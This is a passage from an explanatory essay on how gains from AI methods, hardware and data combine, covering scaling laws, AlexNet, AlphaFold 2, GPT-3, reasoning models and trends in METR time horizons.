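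This doesn't contradict the older comparison, because developers in 2017 didn't have the modern version. But it suggests that the weak scaling came from a particular recipe, not from reading text in order. Without the transformer, improved LSTMs might eventually have captured much of the same gain from larger computers.

### Progress relative to which baseline?

If the benefit of a new method depends on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers trained with more compute each year. All use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. They assume this design makes a transformer twice as efficient at any scale.

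These models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison methods make no progress from year to year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs still grows by about 63 percent a year, even though nobody in this example invents anything after the first year. That growth comes entirely from the transformer's increasing advantage over the LSTM as compute rises.

This affects any estimate that multiplies growth in hardware by growth in methods. If the growth in methods is measured against an old baseline, part of it depends on hardware growth and would stop if hardware stopped growing. The team estimates that a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only about 20-fold from better methods over the decade, compared with 32-fold from hardware under Moore's law. A developer at the frontier gained a factor of thousands from the same inventions.

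The assumed twofold gain from mixtures of experts may be too low. Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The two studies differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

Some methods make models worse until enough hardware is available. Sanderson and colleagues tested several changes thought to depend on scale on small language models. The changes made the smaller of these models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. A lab with only small computers would sensibly reject such a method. If the method became useful at larger sizes, it would be an algorithm overhang.

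### Can a new method really change the slope?

Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that general features of today's language models fix the exponents, regardless of most details of the data or design. Improvements would then change only the coefficients in the scaling law. Within that class of models, a new method would tend to be worth the same factor at every scale, and the separate gains would simply multiply. Their argument allows a different class of models to have better exponents, so it is compatible with a steeper line for transformers than for old LSTMs.

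*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* reports that changes within the transformer can alter the exponent too. The largest effect came from adding layers during training. A 7.4-billion-parameter model trained this way used about 20 times less compute to match a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks, and the reduction grew with scale. The 20-fold figure reflects other improvements since 2020 as well as the added layers.

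In comparisons of optimisers, poor tuning can easily be mistaken for a change in slope. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten alternatives with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. Many were claimed to be twice as fast. After careful tuning, the best were about 1.4 times as fast in models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. According to the fitted curves, Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

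On those figures, larger computers would make the new optimisers less valuable, and a joint release would yield less than the product of the separate gains. But the speedup from the best optimisers grew when a model of fixed size trained on more text. The effect of scale therefore depends partly on whether a developer uses the extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more data.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, offer another explanation for the decline. The best settings change as a model grows, and searching for them again at every size is impractical for labs. Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when their settings followed the right rules, but the advantage quickly vanished with the wrong ones.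 Small errors matter a lot because a 2 percent change in loss can correspond to a 40 percent change in compute.

Two papers from 2026 also suggest that the decline isn't inevitable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, a revised Muon was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and still reached a lower loss at 8 billion. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* describes an optimiser whose advantage over AdamW grows with compute, reaching a saving of about 40 percent.

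The same problem could affect the LSTM result in the opposite direction. A new method's gain seems to shrink if researchers tune that method badly as they scale it up, but it seems to grow if they tune the old method badly instead.

### Vision transformers and 300 million photographs

In image recognition, the value of a new method depended on data. For years the leading designs were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture and so have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. This vision transformer has far fewer built-in assumptions, so it must learn more from examples.

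The vision transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, but outperformed them when trained on the 303 million images in JFT, a private Google collection. In a separate test on random subsets of JFT, a vision transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network when both were trained on 9 million images, and better when both were trained on 90 million. With the full collection, vision transformers needed about a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same performance.

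The new method made results worse on its own but improved them when combined with new data. This is the pattern we would expect from complements, and it looks like strong evidence that releasing data and a method together can be worth more than their separate gains suggest.

Later work weakened the second half of the case. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that a redesigned convolutional network matched or beat a similar-sized vision transformer after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues took a convolutional design from about the same time as the first vision transformers, left its architecture unchanged, tuned simple settings such as the learning rate, and trained it on a newer version of JFT with about 4 billion images.

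"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" reports that its largest convolutional network reached 90.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 hours of processor time. The paper estimates that vision transformers with scores of 90.2 and 90.3 percent would need 120,000 and 130,000 hours on the same processors. The comparison is approximate, since the convolutional network was designed for those processors and runs less well on others. Still, the paper argues that many earlier comparisons used weak convolutional networks, and that there is no strong evidence that vision transformers are better when both are tested fairly.

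Vision transformers seem to need more data than convolutional networks, so a shortage of images would have held them back. But the large image collections also helped convolutional networks. The best result for the same family of convolutional networks was 86.8 percent without extra images and as much as 90.4 percent with training on JFT, so most of the benefit of the new data was available without the new method.

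## AlexNet in 2012: neural networks, graphics chips and ImageNet

Convolutional networks became the leading design for image recognition largely because of the 2012 round of an annual contest. Each team wrote a program to name the main object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. The program could make five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest, gives the best error rates as 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet after its lead author, Alex Krizhevsky. Its error rate was 16.4 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

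Fei-Fei Li, whose group created the ImageNet picture collection used in the contest, later said that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time". She meant neural networks, big data and graphics chips. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes Li and gives much the same account. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a technical survey, also attributes the successes of the early 2010s to three factors coming together. If these accounts are right, AlexNet is an example of method, hardware and data overhangs being used together.

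### Who built the three inputs, and why

The methods were the oldest of the three. Networks like AlexNet learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Hinton and two colleagues popularised it in 1986. Yann LeCun then used it to train convolutional networks to read handwriting, and by the mid-1990s banks were processing cheques with them. At one point LeCun's system read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. But the networks did badly on larger and more complex pictures, and many researchers moved on to other methods. Schmidhuber's *2011* (2021) traces backpropagation to a 1970 thesis and convolutional networks to Kunihiko Fukushima's work of 1979.

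The hardware was developed for video games. A graphics chip draws a scene by splitting the work among hundreds of small processors, and competition to sell to gamers had made these chips cheap. But they were hard to use for anything else. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) explain in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that until 2007 programmers had to translate a problem into graphics operations. CUDA, which the chipmaker Nvidia announced in 2006, removed that obstacle by letting people program the chips in a language similar to C.

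Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. CUDA attracted little interest at first. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70 percent by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. This was a simple hardware overhang, since millions of gaming computers had fast chips that few people used for anything but games.

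But graphics chips provided only the last part of the computing power that neural networks needed. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) estimates that networks needed about a million times the power of a 1990 computer to make real headway on hard problems, and that machines this powerful started to appear in about 2008. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) estimate that ordinary processors improved more than 60,000-fold between 1991 and 2011, and that switching to graphics chips gave a further 50- to 100-fold gain. Of the combined three- to six-million-fold gain, ordinary processors contributed nearly five orders of magnitude and graphics chips about two.

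Li began work on ImageNet in 2007. Her earlier collection of 9,000 pictures had convinced her that vision programs did better with larger and more varied sets of examples, and she wanted pictures of every kind of object that people commonly encounter. She and a student calculated that hiring undergraduates to choose and label the pictures would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a recently launched online marketplace for small tasks, cut this to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million pictures, which covered nearly 22,000 categories.

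ImageNet got little attention when it came out in 2009, so Li's group started an annual contest using a smaller set with 1.2 million training pictures. Neither Li nor Huang had been thinking about neural networks, but that alone doesn't show that the timing was a coincidence.

### Six days of training

AlexNet was similar in design to LeCun's networks of the 1990s but far larger. LeCun described a network with 60,000 parameters in 1998, and AlexNet had 60 million. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics chips. In that time the network went through the 1.2 million pictures about 90 times. It needed two chips because it didn't fit in the three gigabytes of memory on one.

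Other teams found that graphics chips trained large networks roughly 40 to 115 times as fast as ordinary processors. At those rates, training AlexNet on one ordinary processor would have taken between about 1.2 and 3.5 years. In six days, that processor would have got through the pictures about once at most. (These are rough figures, since they apply speedups measured on other chips and networks.)

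Some of AlexNet's methods were new, so it was not simply an old method run on faster hardware. It used a simpler activation function that made a small test network train six times as fast. It also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on particular combinations of them. Even 1.2 million pictures were too few for a network this large, but better methods partly made up for the shortage. Without dropout, or without random crops and mirror images of the training pictures, the network would have memorised too much and done worse on new pictures. Schmidhuber accepts that the new activation function and dropout helped, but argues that neither was necessary to win such contests.

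Krizhevsky and colleagues thought their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". (GPUs are graphics chips.) They had already tried more of both:

| Version of AlexNet | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaging their predictions | 16.4% |
| One network, first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures | 16.6% |
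| Seven networks, two of them first trained on all 15 million | 15.3% |

Five times the computing reduced the error by 1.8 percentage points, and about 12 times as many pictures reduced it by 1.6. If each change removed the same proportion of errors whether or not the other was present, the two together would give an error of about 15.0 percent. The measured error of 15.3 percent is close, but this isn't a proper test of that assumption, because only two of the seven networks had the extra training, and those two also had an extra layer.

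### What each input achieved without the others

ImageNet on its own didn't produce a breakthrough. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, which learn a boundary between categories from image features that researchers have mostly designed by hand. After two years of small gains, Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right. Adding a graphics chip wasn't enough either. In 2011 a team from the University of Amsterdam used one to train a support vector machine and won the contest's separate task of locating objects, but its error rate in the main task was 31.0 percent, compared with the winner's 25.8 percent.

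Graphics chips made neural networks much faster to train before they were trained on ImageNet. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks 12 to 72 times faster than on an ordinary processor. They could train a network with about 100 million parameters, more than AlexNet had, in around a day instead of several weeks. However, the network learned from unlabelled pictures, and they compared only speed.

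In December of the same year, Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported a 95- to 115-fold speedup for convolutional networks in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*. They trained their network on only 24,300 pictures of toys, and its error rate was 8.6 percent. A 2004 system that combined a convolutional network with a support vector machine had already reached 5.9 percent. Scherer and Behnke wrote that the ability of such networks to recognise objects in detailed photographs was largely unexplored, and they planned to try large collections of these photographs next.

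Faster training began to produce record results in 2010. Cireşan and colleagues trained plain neural networks, without convolution, by ordinary backpropagation on a graphics chip and got the best result so far on a standard test of handwritten digits. Training the best network took 114.5 hours. At the 40-fold speedup they report, an ordinary processor would have needed about six months. They had only 60,000 images, so their program kept stretching and rotating them to create a nearly endless supply of training examples. They concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

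In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained convolutional networks on a computer with two GTX 480 chips and two GTX 580s. AlexNet later used GTX 580s too. The table compares this group's results with AlexNet's.

| Test | Published | Training pictures | Previous best error | New error | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
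| Handwritten digits | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.39% | 0.35% | 10% |
| Toys seen from different angles | January 2011 | 24,300 | 2.87% | 2.53% | 12% |
| Chinese characters | February 2012 | 939,000 | 10.01% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Small colour photographs | February 2012 | 50,000 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39% |
| ImageNet (AlexNet) | Late 2012 | 1.2 million | 25.8% | 16.4% | 36% |

AlexNet reduced errors by about the same proportion as the neural networks of early 2012, including one trained on only 50,000 photographs. If large datasets greatly increased the advantage of neural networks over other methods, we might expect a larger reduction on ImageNet. But the comparison is loose, because the tests differ in difficulty and neural networks already held some of the earlier records.

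None of these results comes from a test of all eight combinations of the three inputs, which would show whether they multiplied. Krizhevsky and colleagues changed one part at a time. For example, a network with half as many filters in most layers, which fitted on one chip, had an error rate 1.2 percentage points higher. The earlier networks on graphics chips learned from other pictures and faced other tests, so their results can't supply the missing combinations.

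The contribution of hardware is the easiest to work out, because an ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic as a graphics chip and would eventually produce much the same network. Hardware and algorithm gains in training time multiply for the same reason as in Grötschel's planning model.

It is harder to determine how methods and data combined. ImageNet helped support vector machines only modestly, and neural networks set records without it, but we can't tell from either fact how much worse AlexNet would have done with a tenth of the pictures. One could test this by training AlexNet and a support vector machine on a tenth of ImageNet and then on all of it, to see whether the network's advantage grew with more data. The contest results can't settle the question because every team had the same training set.

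### A jump of three to six years

AI Impacts estimates in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* that AlexNet's improvement equalled three to six years of earlier progress. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and another such fall would have brought it to 23.4 percent in 2012. AlexNet was seven points better than that, which is about three years of progress at 2.4 points a year. AI Impacts prefers scales that account for errors becoming harder to remove as they get rarer. The improvement equals about four years of progress when measured by the logarithm of the error rate, or six when measured by its inverse.

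The trend before AlexNet consists of only two contests, so its slope is very uncertain. Two other reasonable choices give quite different results:

| Error scale | AI Impacts' estimate | Using the 2010 test pictures throughout | If other methods made no progress in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of pictures wrong | 3 years | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 4 years | 3.5 years | 10 years |
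| Inverse of the error rate | 6 years | 5 years | 13 years |

The middle column uses error rates that Krizhevsky and colleagues report on a single set of test pictures: 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.7 for the best method published since, and 17.0 for AlexNet. The last column reflects that nobody else in 2012 beat the previous year's winner. If other methods gained only 2.4 points in two years, they improved at half the pace AI Impacts assumed. On the inverse scale, AlexNet's jump would then be one of the few that equal more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace.

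That last column is probably too high, because the 2012 pictures seem to have been slightly harder. A single AlexNet network had an error rate of 17.0 percent on the 2010 pictures and 18.2 percent on the 2012 ones. Other methods may therefore have improved a little even if their scores did not.

Progress stayed faster after AlexNet than it had been before. The winning error rate was 11.7 percent in 2013, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 6.7 percent for 2014, 3.57 for 2015 and 2.25 for 2017. AlexNet cut the previous winner's error rate by 36 percent, and the next three winners each cut the rate of the year before, by 29, 43 and 47 percent. On a logarithmic scale, 2012 looks more like the start of a faster trend than a one-off jump.

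A single release of stored-up capability would more likely produce a jump and then a return to the earlier pace. One reason the pace didn't fall back may be that AlexNet attracted far more effort. The 2013 contest had 24 teams, most of which used convolutional networks, compared with 21 teams in the previous three years combined. Later winners had the same 1.2 million training pictures, so progress on this test didn't depend on the bigger datasets that Krizhevsky and colleagues had expected to help.

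### A convergence, or one step in a sequence

Schmidhuber disagrees with Li's account. He directed the Swiss lab where Cireşan worked, and says its networks won four image contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012. In his view, the only really important task at the time was to speed up known methods with graphics chips, and his lab had already done it. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), from his lab, describes most contest-winning networks since 2009 as extensions of an algorithm more than 40 years old.

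Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in this version of events, as Li has in hers, but contemporary records support much of it. In March 2012, months before AlexNet, Schmidhuber (2012) listed contests that neural networks had won since 2009, including three for handwriting in 2009 and one each for traffic signs and Chinese characters in 2011. Raschka, in *Machine Learning FAQ*, also lists convolutional networks on graphics chips from 2006, 2009 and 2010. Hinton's own group used CUDA to train a speech recognition network in 2009, and Hinton then told a conference of researchers to buy Nvidia's cards.

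The Chinese character network is the best evidence against Li's claim that the three elements first converged in AlexNet. It was a convolutional network trained on a graphics chip with 939,000 labelled pictures, nearly as many as AlexNet used, and it had 3,755 categories instead of 1,000. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that training would have taken more than a year without the chip. The pictures were much simpler, though. Each was 48 by 48 grey pixels, while AlexNet's input was about 65 times larger. Scherer and Behnke had not known whether these networks would work on a large collection of detailed photographs. Li's claim therefore holds for that kind of dataset, but not for large labelled datasets in general.

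Large clusters of computers could also provide enough computing power without graphics chips. In the same year as AlexNet, Google researchers used one to scale up a network, its data and its computing together. *Building High Level Features* describes how they trained the network on frames from YouTube videos, and according to Dean it was about 100 times larger than earlier networks. Some of its artificial neurons learned to respond to faces or cats without any labels. A company with enough ordinary machines could therefore have trained a network of AlexNet's size without CUDA, but this would have been much harder for three researchers at a university.

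Whether AlexNet counts as overhangs being released together depends on the period chosen. Neural networks on graphics chips were setting records by 2010, and ImageNet had been available since 2009. A three-year period includes the hardware, algorithm and data releases. Within 2012 alone, the main new release was of data, as neural networks began to use ImageNet.

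## Later cases: protein folding, large language models and reasoning models

In protein folding, the last input to arrive was a method, rather than a dataset as with AlexNet. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a specific three-dimensional shape, and for about 50 years scientists had tried to predict that shape from the order of the amino acids. Every two years, researchers test their programs in a contest called CASP, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, did so well that the organisers called the problem solved.

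CASP's main score is roughly the percentage of a protein that a program places correctly. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports that the best median score on the hardest proteins was about 40 in 2016, 58.9 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. If scores had kept rising at the 2016–2018 pace, the 2020 score would have been about 78, so AlphaFold 2 was only about a year ahead of the trend. It was about four years ahead on the logarithm of the error and about twelve years ahead on the inverse of the error, the other two scales that AI Impacts used for AlexNet.

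The choice of scale matters a lot here because the error fell so far, from 41 to 13. The trend is also based on only two contests. DeepMind's first AlphaFold set the 2018 score, itself a large improvement after years of slow progress, so an earlier baseline would make the 2020 result look more exceptional.

### A new method for old data

Biologists had been depositing measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since 1971, and by 2021 it had about 175,000 entries. Jumper, Evans and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on structures released by the end of April 2018 (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021). Teams preparing for that summer's contest could have used the same structures.

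Data on protein sequences had also been accumulating. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, they tend to change together as the protein evolves, so comparing many related proteins gives clues about their shape. According to *Starting at Go*, sequence data grew explosively in the early 2000s, and by around 2010 researchers were turning to statistical methods that used it. BFD, one of the databases AlphaFold 2 searches, covers 2.2 billion sequences.

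The hardware was less remarkable. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. *OpenProteinSet* describes a later replication on 44 A100 graphics chips, which scored 73.8 on proteins from the next contest, against 74.6 for the original. The replication used AlphaFold 2's trained network for one step because training everything from scratch would have cost too much. Still, it suggests that a well-funded group outside Google could have found enough computing power.

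The transformer, introduced in 2017, is built mainly on attention, which lets a network learn which parts of its input should influence one another. This suits proteins, because amino acids far apart on the chain often end up side by side when it folds. Earlier programs had mostly reduced the related sequences to summary statistics, predicted distances with a convolutional network, and then used a separate physics program to find a shape that fitted those distances. AlphaFold 2 reads the aligned sequences directly and produces the coordinates itself, so its designers could train nearly the whole system together.

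Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who had built his own structure predictor, wrote in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that AlphaFold 2 had "numerous conceptual innovations that have nothing to do with compute power". If that's right, AlphaFold 2 is mainly a case of a new method releasing a data overhang. Attention mechanisms dated from 2014 and the transformer from 2017, but much of the rest of the method was new, so it was not part of an algorithm overhang.

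### Two databases that could replace each other

Jumper and colleagues ran one of the few published tests of all four combinations of two inputs. They reran the trained system on the 2020 contest proteins with BFD alone, with MGnify (another large sequence database) alone, with both, and with neither.

| Databases available | Change in mean score |
|---|---|
| Both | 0 |
| MGnify only | −0.4 |
| BFD only | −0.7 |
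| Neither | −6.1 |

Compared with using neither database, adding BFD alone raises the score by 5.4 points and adding MGnify alone raises it by 5.7. Adding both raises it by only 6.1, less than the 11.1-point sum of the separate gains. The databases are close substitutes because AlphaFold 2 needs about 30 related sequences to work well and gains little from more than 100, and either database usually supplies enough. Scores for most proteins barely changed in any of the tests, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

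The two databases together were worth roughly a quarter of the 24-point rise in the overall median score between 2018 and 2020. This is only a rough guide because it compares a mean with a median. The test also measures how much sequences help when the system makes a prediction, not when it learns.

Jumper and colleagues also removed parts of the network one at a time and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. Two of them overlap heavily. Both update the network's estimate of how pairs of amino acids relate, and the network is highly accurate with either one, though more accurate with both.

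None of these tests varied the number of training structures or the amount of hardware, so they can't show whether the gains from methods, data and chips multiplied. The contest offers a looser comparison. Several rival teams also used BFD, and every team had access to the same public structures, yet the next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms, compared with 0.96 for AlphaFold 2. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) This suggests that the method accounted for most of the difference between teams in 2020. It doesn't show how well the same method would have done with the much smaller databases of 2000. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* also notes major improvements from other groups in the same contest.

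### GPT-3 and the known curve

OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, was much more deliberate. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. By the 6ND rule, training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The transformer had been available for three years, and its advantage over older designs grows with scale. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had existed for more than a decade. The graphics chips had been on sale since 2017. The last requirement was a developer willing to use enough of them for a single model, which OpenAI did on a cluster that Microsoft provided.

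OpenAI could also roughly predict what it would get for the money. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling law in January 2020, a few months before GPT-3. OpenAI then trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens each, and reported that loss still followed the expected curve with only small deviations. OpenAI had measured the return on one of the three inputs and then bought much more of it, so it would be odd to say the three came together by chance.

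The eight versions isolate the effect of hardware better than anything in the AlphaFold case, because the method and the training text stayed the same while compute rose about 1,400-fold. The closest to a controlled comparison for methods and data is Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that used the same amount of training compute and did substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. The difference is equivalent to a two- to fivefold efficiency gain each year.

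The 2020 recipe has results at small and large budgets, but the 2025 recipe has them only at a large one. To test whether five years of better methods and data improved results by the same factor at both scales, someone would also need to train the 2025 recipe on the smallest GPT-3 budget. Even then, the comparison would not separate the effect of methods from that of data.

OpenAI had about 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages but trained GPT-3 on fewer than half of them. In total, GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended about 20. Much of the data overhang remained after GPT-3, and developers continued to draw on it over the following years.

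GPT-3 doesn't seem to have broken the trend either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. METR estimates a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019, and nine seconds for GPT-3, released in May 2020. That implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average of six and a half months for 2019 to 2025. This is weak evidence, because there are so few early models that GPT-3 itself helps to determine the trend. Still, releasing large overhangs together should have caused some visible departure from it.

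GPT-3 also fits Ho and colleagues' finding that compute contributed more than better algorithms. Its design was close to GPT-2's, and the main changes were a larger model and a larger budget.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. To make one, a developer trains a capable language model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out many step-by-step attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The trained model writes far more before it answers, so it uses more computing power on each question.

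When o1 was released, reinforcement learning was decades old, and GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point, had been out for four months. It isn't obvious which input came last. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so a much weaker model would have had little to learn from. The last input may have been a good enough model as much as a good enough training method.

Some of the training problems also existed already. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a project that searched 450,000 proposed changes to public software for ones that came with usable tests. It ended up with 21,336 tasks, less than 5 percent. Developers have had to build most other problems from scratch, and more than 35 companies have started selling them. There was therefore a data overhang in code, but it was small compared with the web text available for pre-training.

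In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, their estimates of this compute-equivalent gain range from none to 100-fold, with a central figure of about tenfold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built from.

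If effective compute was growing about 15-fold a year, a tenfold gain equals roughly ten months of ordinary progress. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had to guess which models were built on which, and they ignored other improvements made at the same time.

They also tried to split the tenfold gain between reasoning training and longer thinking, using two of Anthropic's models, and found that each contributed about equally, or a little over threefold. They calculated the contribution of longer thinking by dividing the total gain by the gain without extended thinking, so the two parts must multiply to the total. Their comparison lacks the older model, without reasoning training, given the same long thinking time. If that model would have gained less than threefold from the extra time, which seems likely, then training and thinking time are complements, and the even split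 does not show their interaction.

### How fast reinforcement learning grew

The first reinforcement learning runs used a small part of the hardware that labs already had. According to Kourabi and Patel, Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro used less than 5 percent as much compute as pre-training, and Alibaba's Qwen models were at around 5 percent. At those levels, a large increase in reinforcement learning adds relatively little to total training compute. If a lab uses 5 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, increasing that tenfold raises the total by only 43 percent. A second tenfold increase would quadruple the total.

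For a while, then, reinforcement learning could grow much faster than the supply of chips. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, seven months after o1, it said it had scaled up reinforcement learning by another factor of ten. Overall training compute takes more than a year to grow that much. But nobody outside the labs has enough data to fit a trend.

Outsiders disagree about whether OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model. Kourabi and Patel report that all three used GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. That would be close to a natural experiment, and strong evidence that reinforcement learning released a large amount of capability from an existing model. But Ho and Berg think o3 may well have been based on the later GPT-4.1, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes GPT-5 only as the result of scaling post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5.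 Even if the base model stayed fixed, reinforcement learning, the supply of problems and thinking time all increased together.

Greenblatt had seen good arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

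### Whether progress accelerated after 2024

Later data make the acceleration look larger. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

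METR's own estimates are similar, though they depend somewhat on the tasks chosen. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows this with two versions of METR's task collection.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The post *METR time horizons* puts growth in these figures at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute and labs could no longer expand it so cheaply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that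 some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Growth can slow and still be exponential, so this doesn't settle whether the forecast was right.

Part of the apparent acceleration could come from how METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. A model that can do the easier ones will therefore soon manage the rest, and its measured horizon will rise sharply. The best models' horizons passed through this range between early 2023 and early 2025, the same period in which reasoning models appeared.

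This can't be the full explanation, because horizons kept growing quickly after leaving that range. On METR's revised tasks, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, though the margin of error on the second figure is wide. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long humans take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, even though the horizons themselves changed much more.

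The more serious limitation is that Epoch AI's three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

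Results on everyday work may also differ considerably from benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. The acceleration is therefore well established for checkable tasks, but much less so for other work.

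Its cause is harder to identify. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer thinking and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so the trend data can't show the effect of each or whether they strengthened one another.

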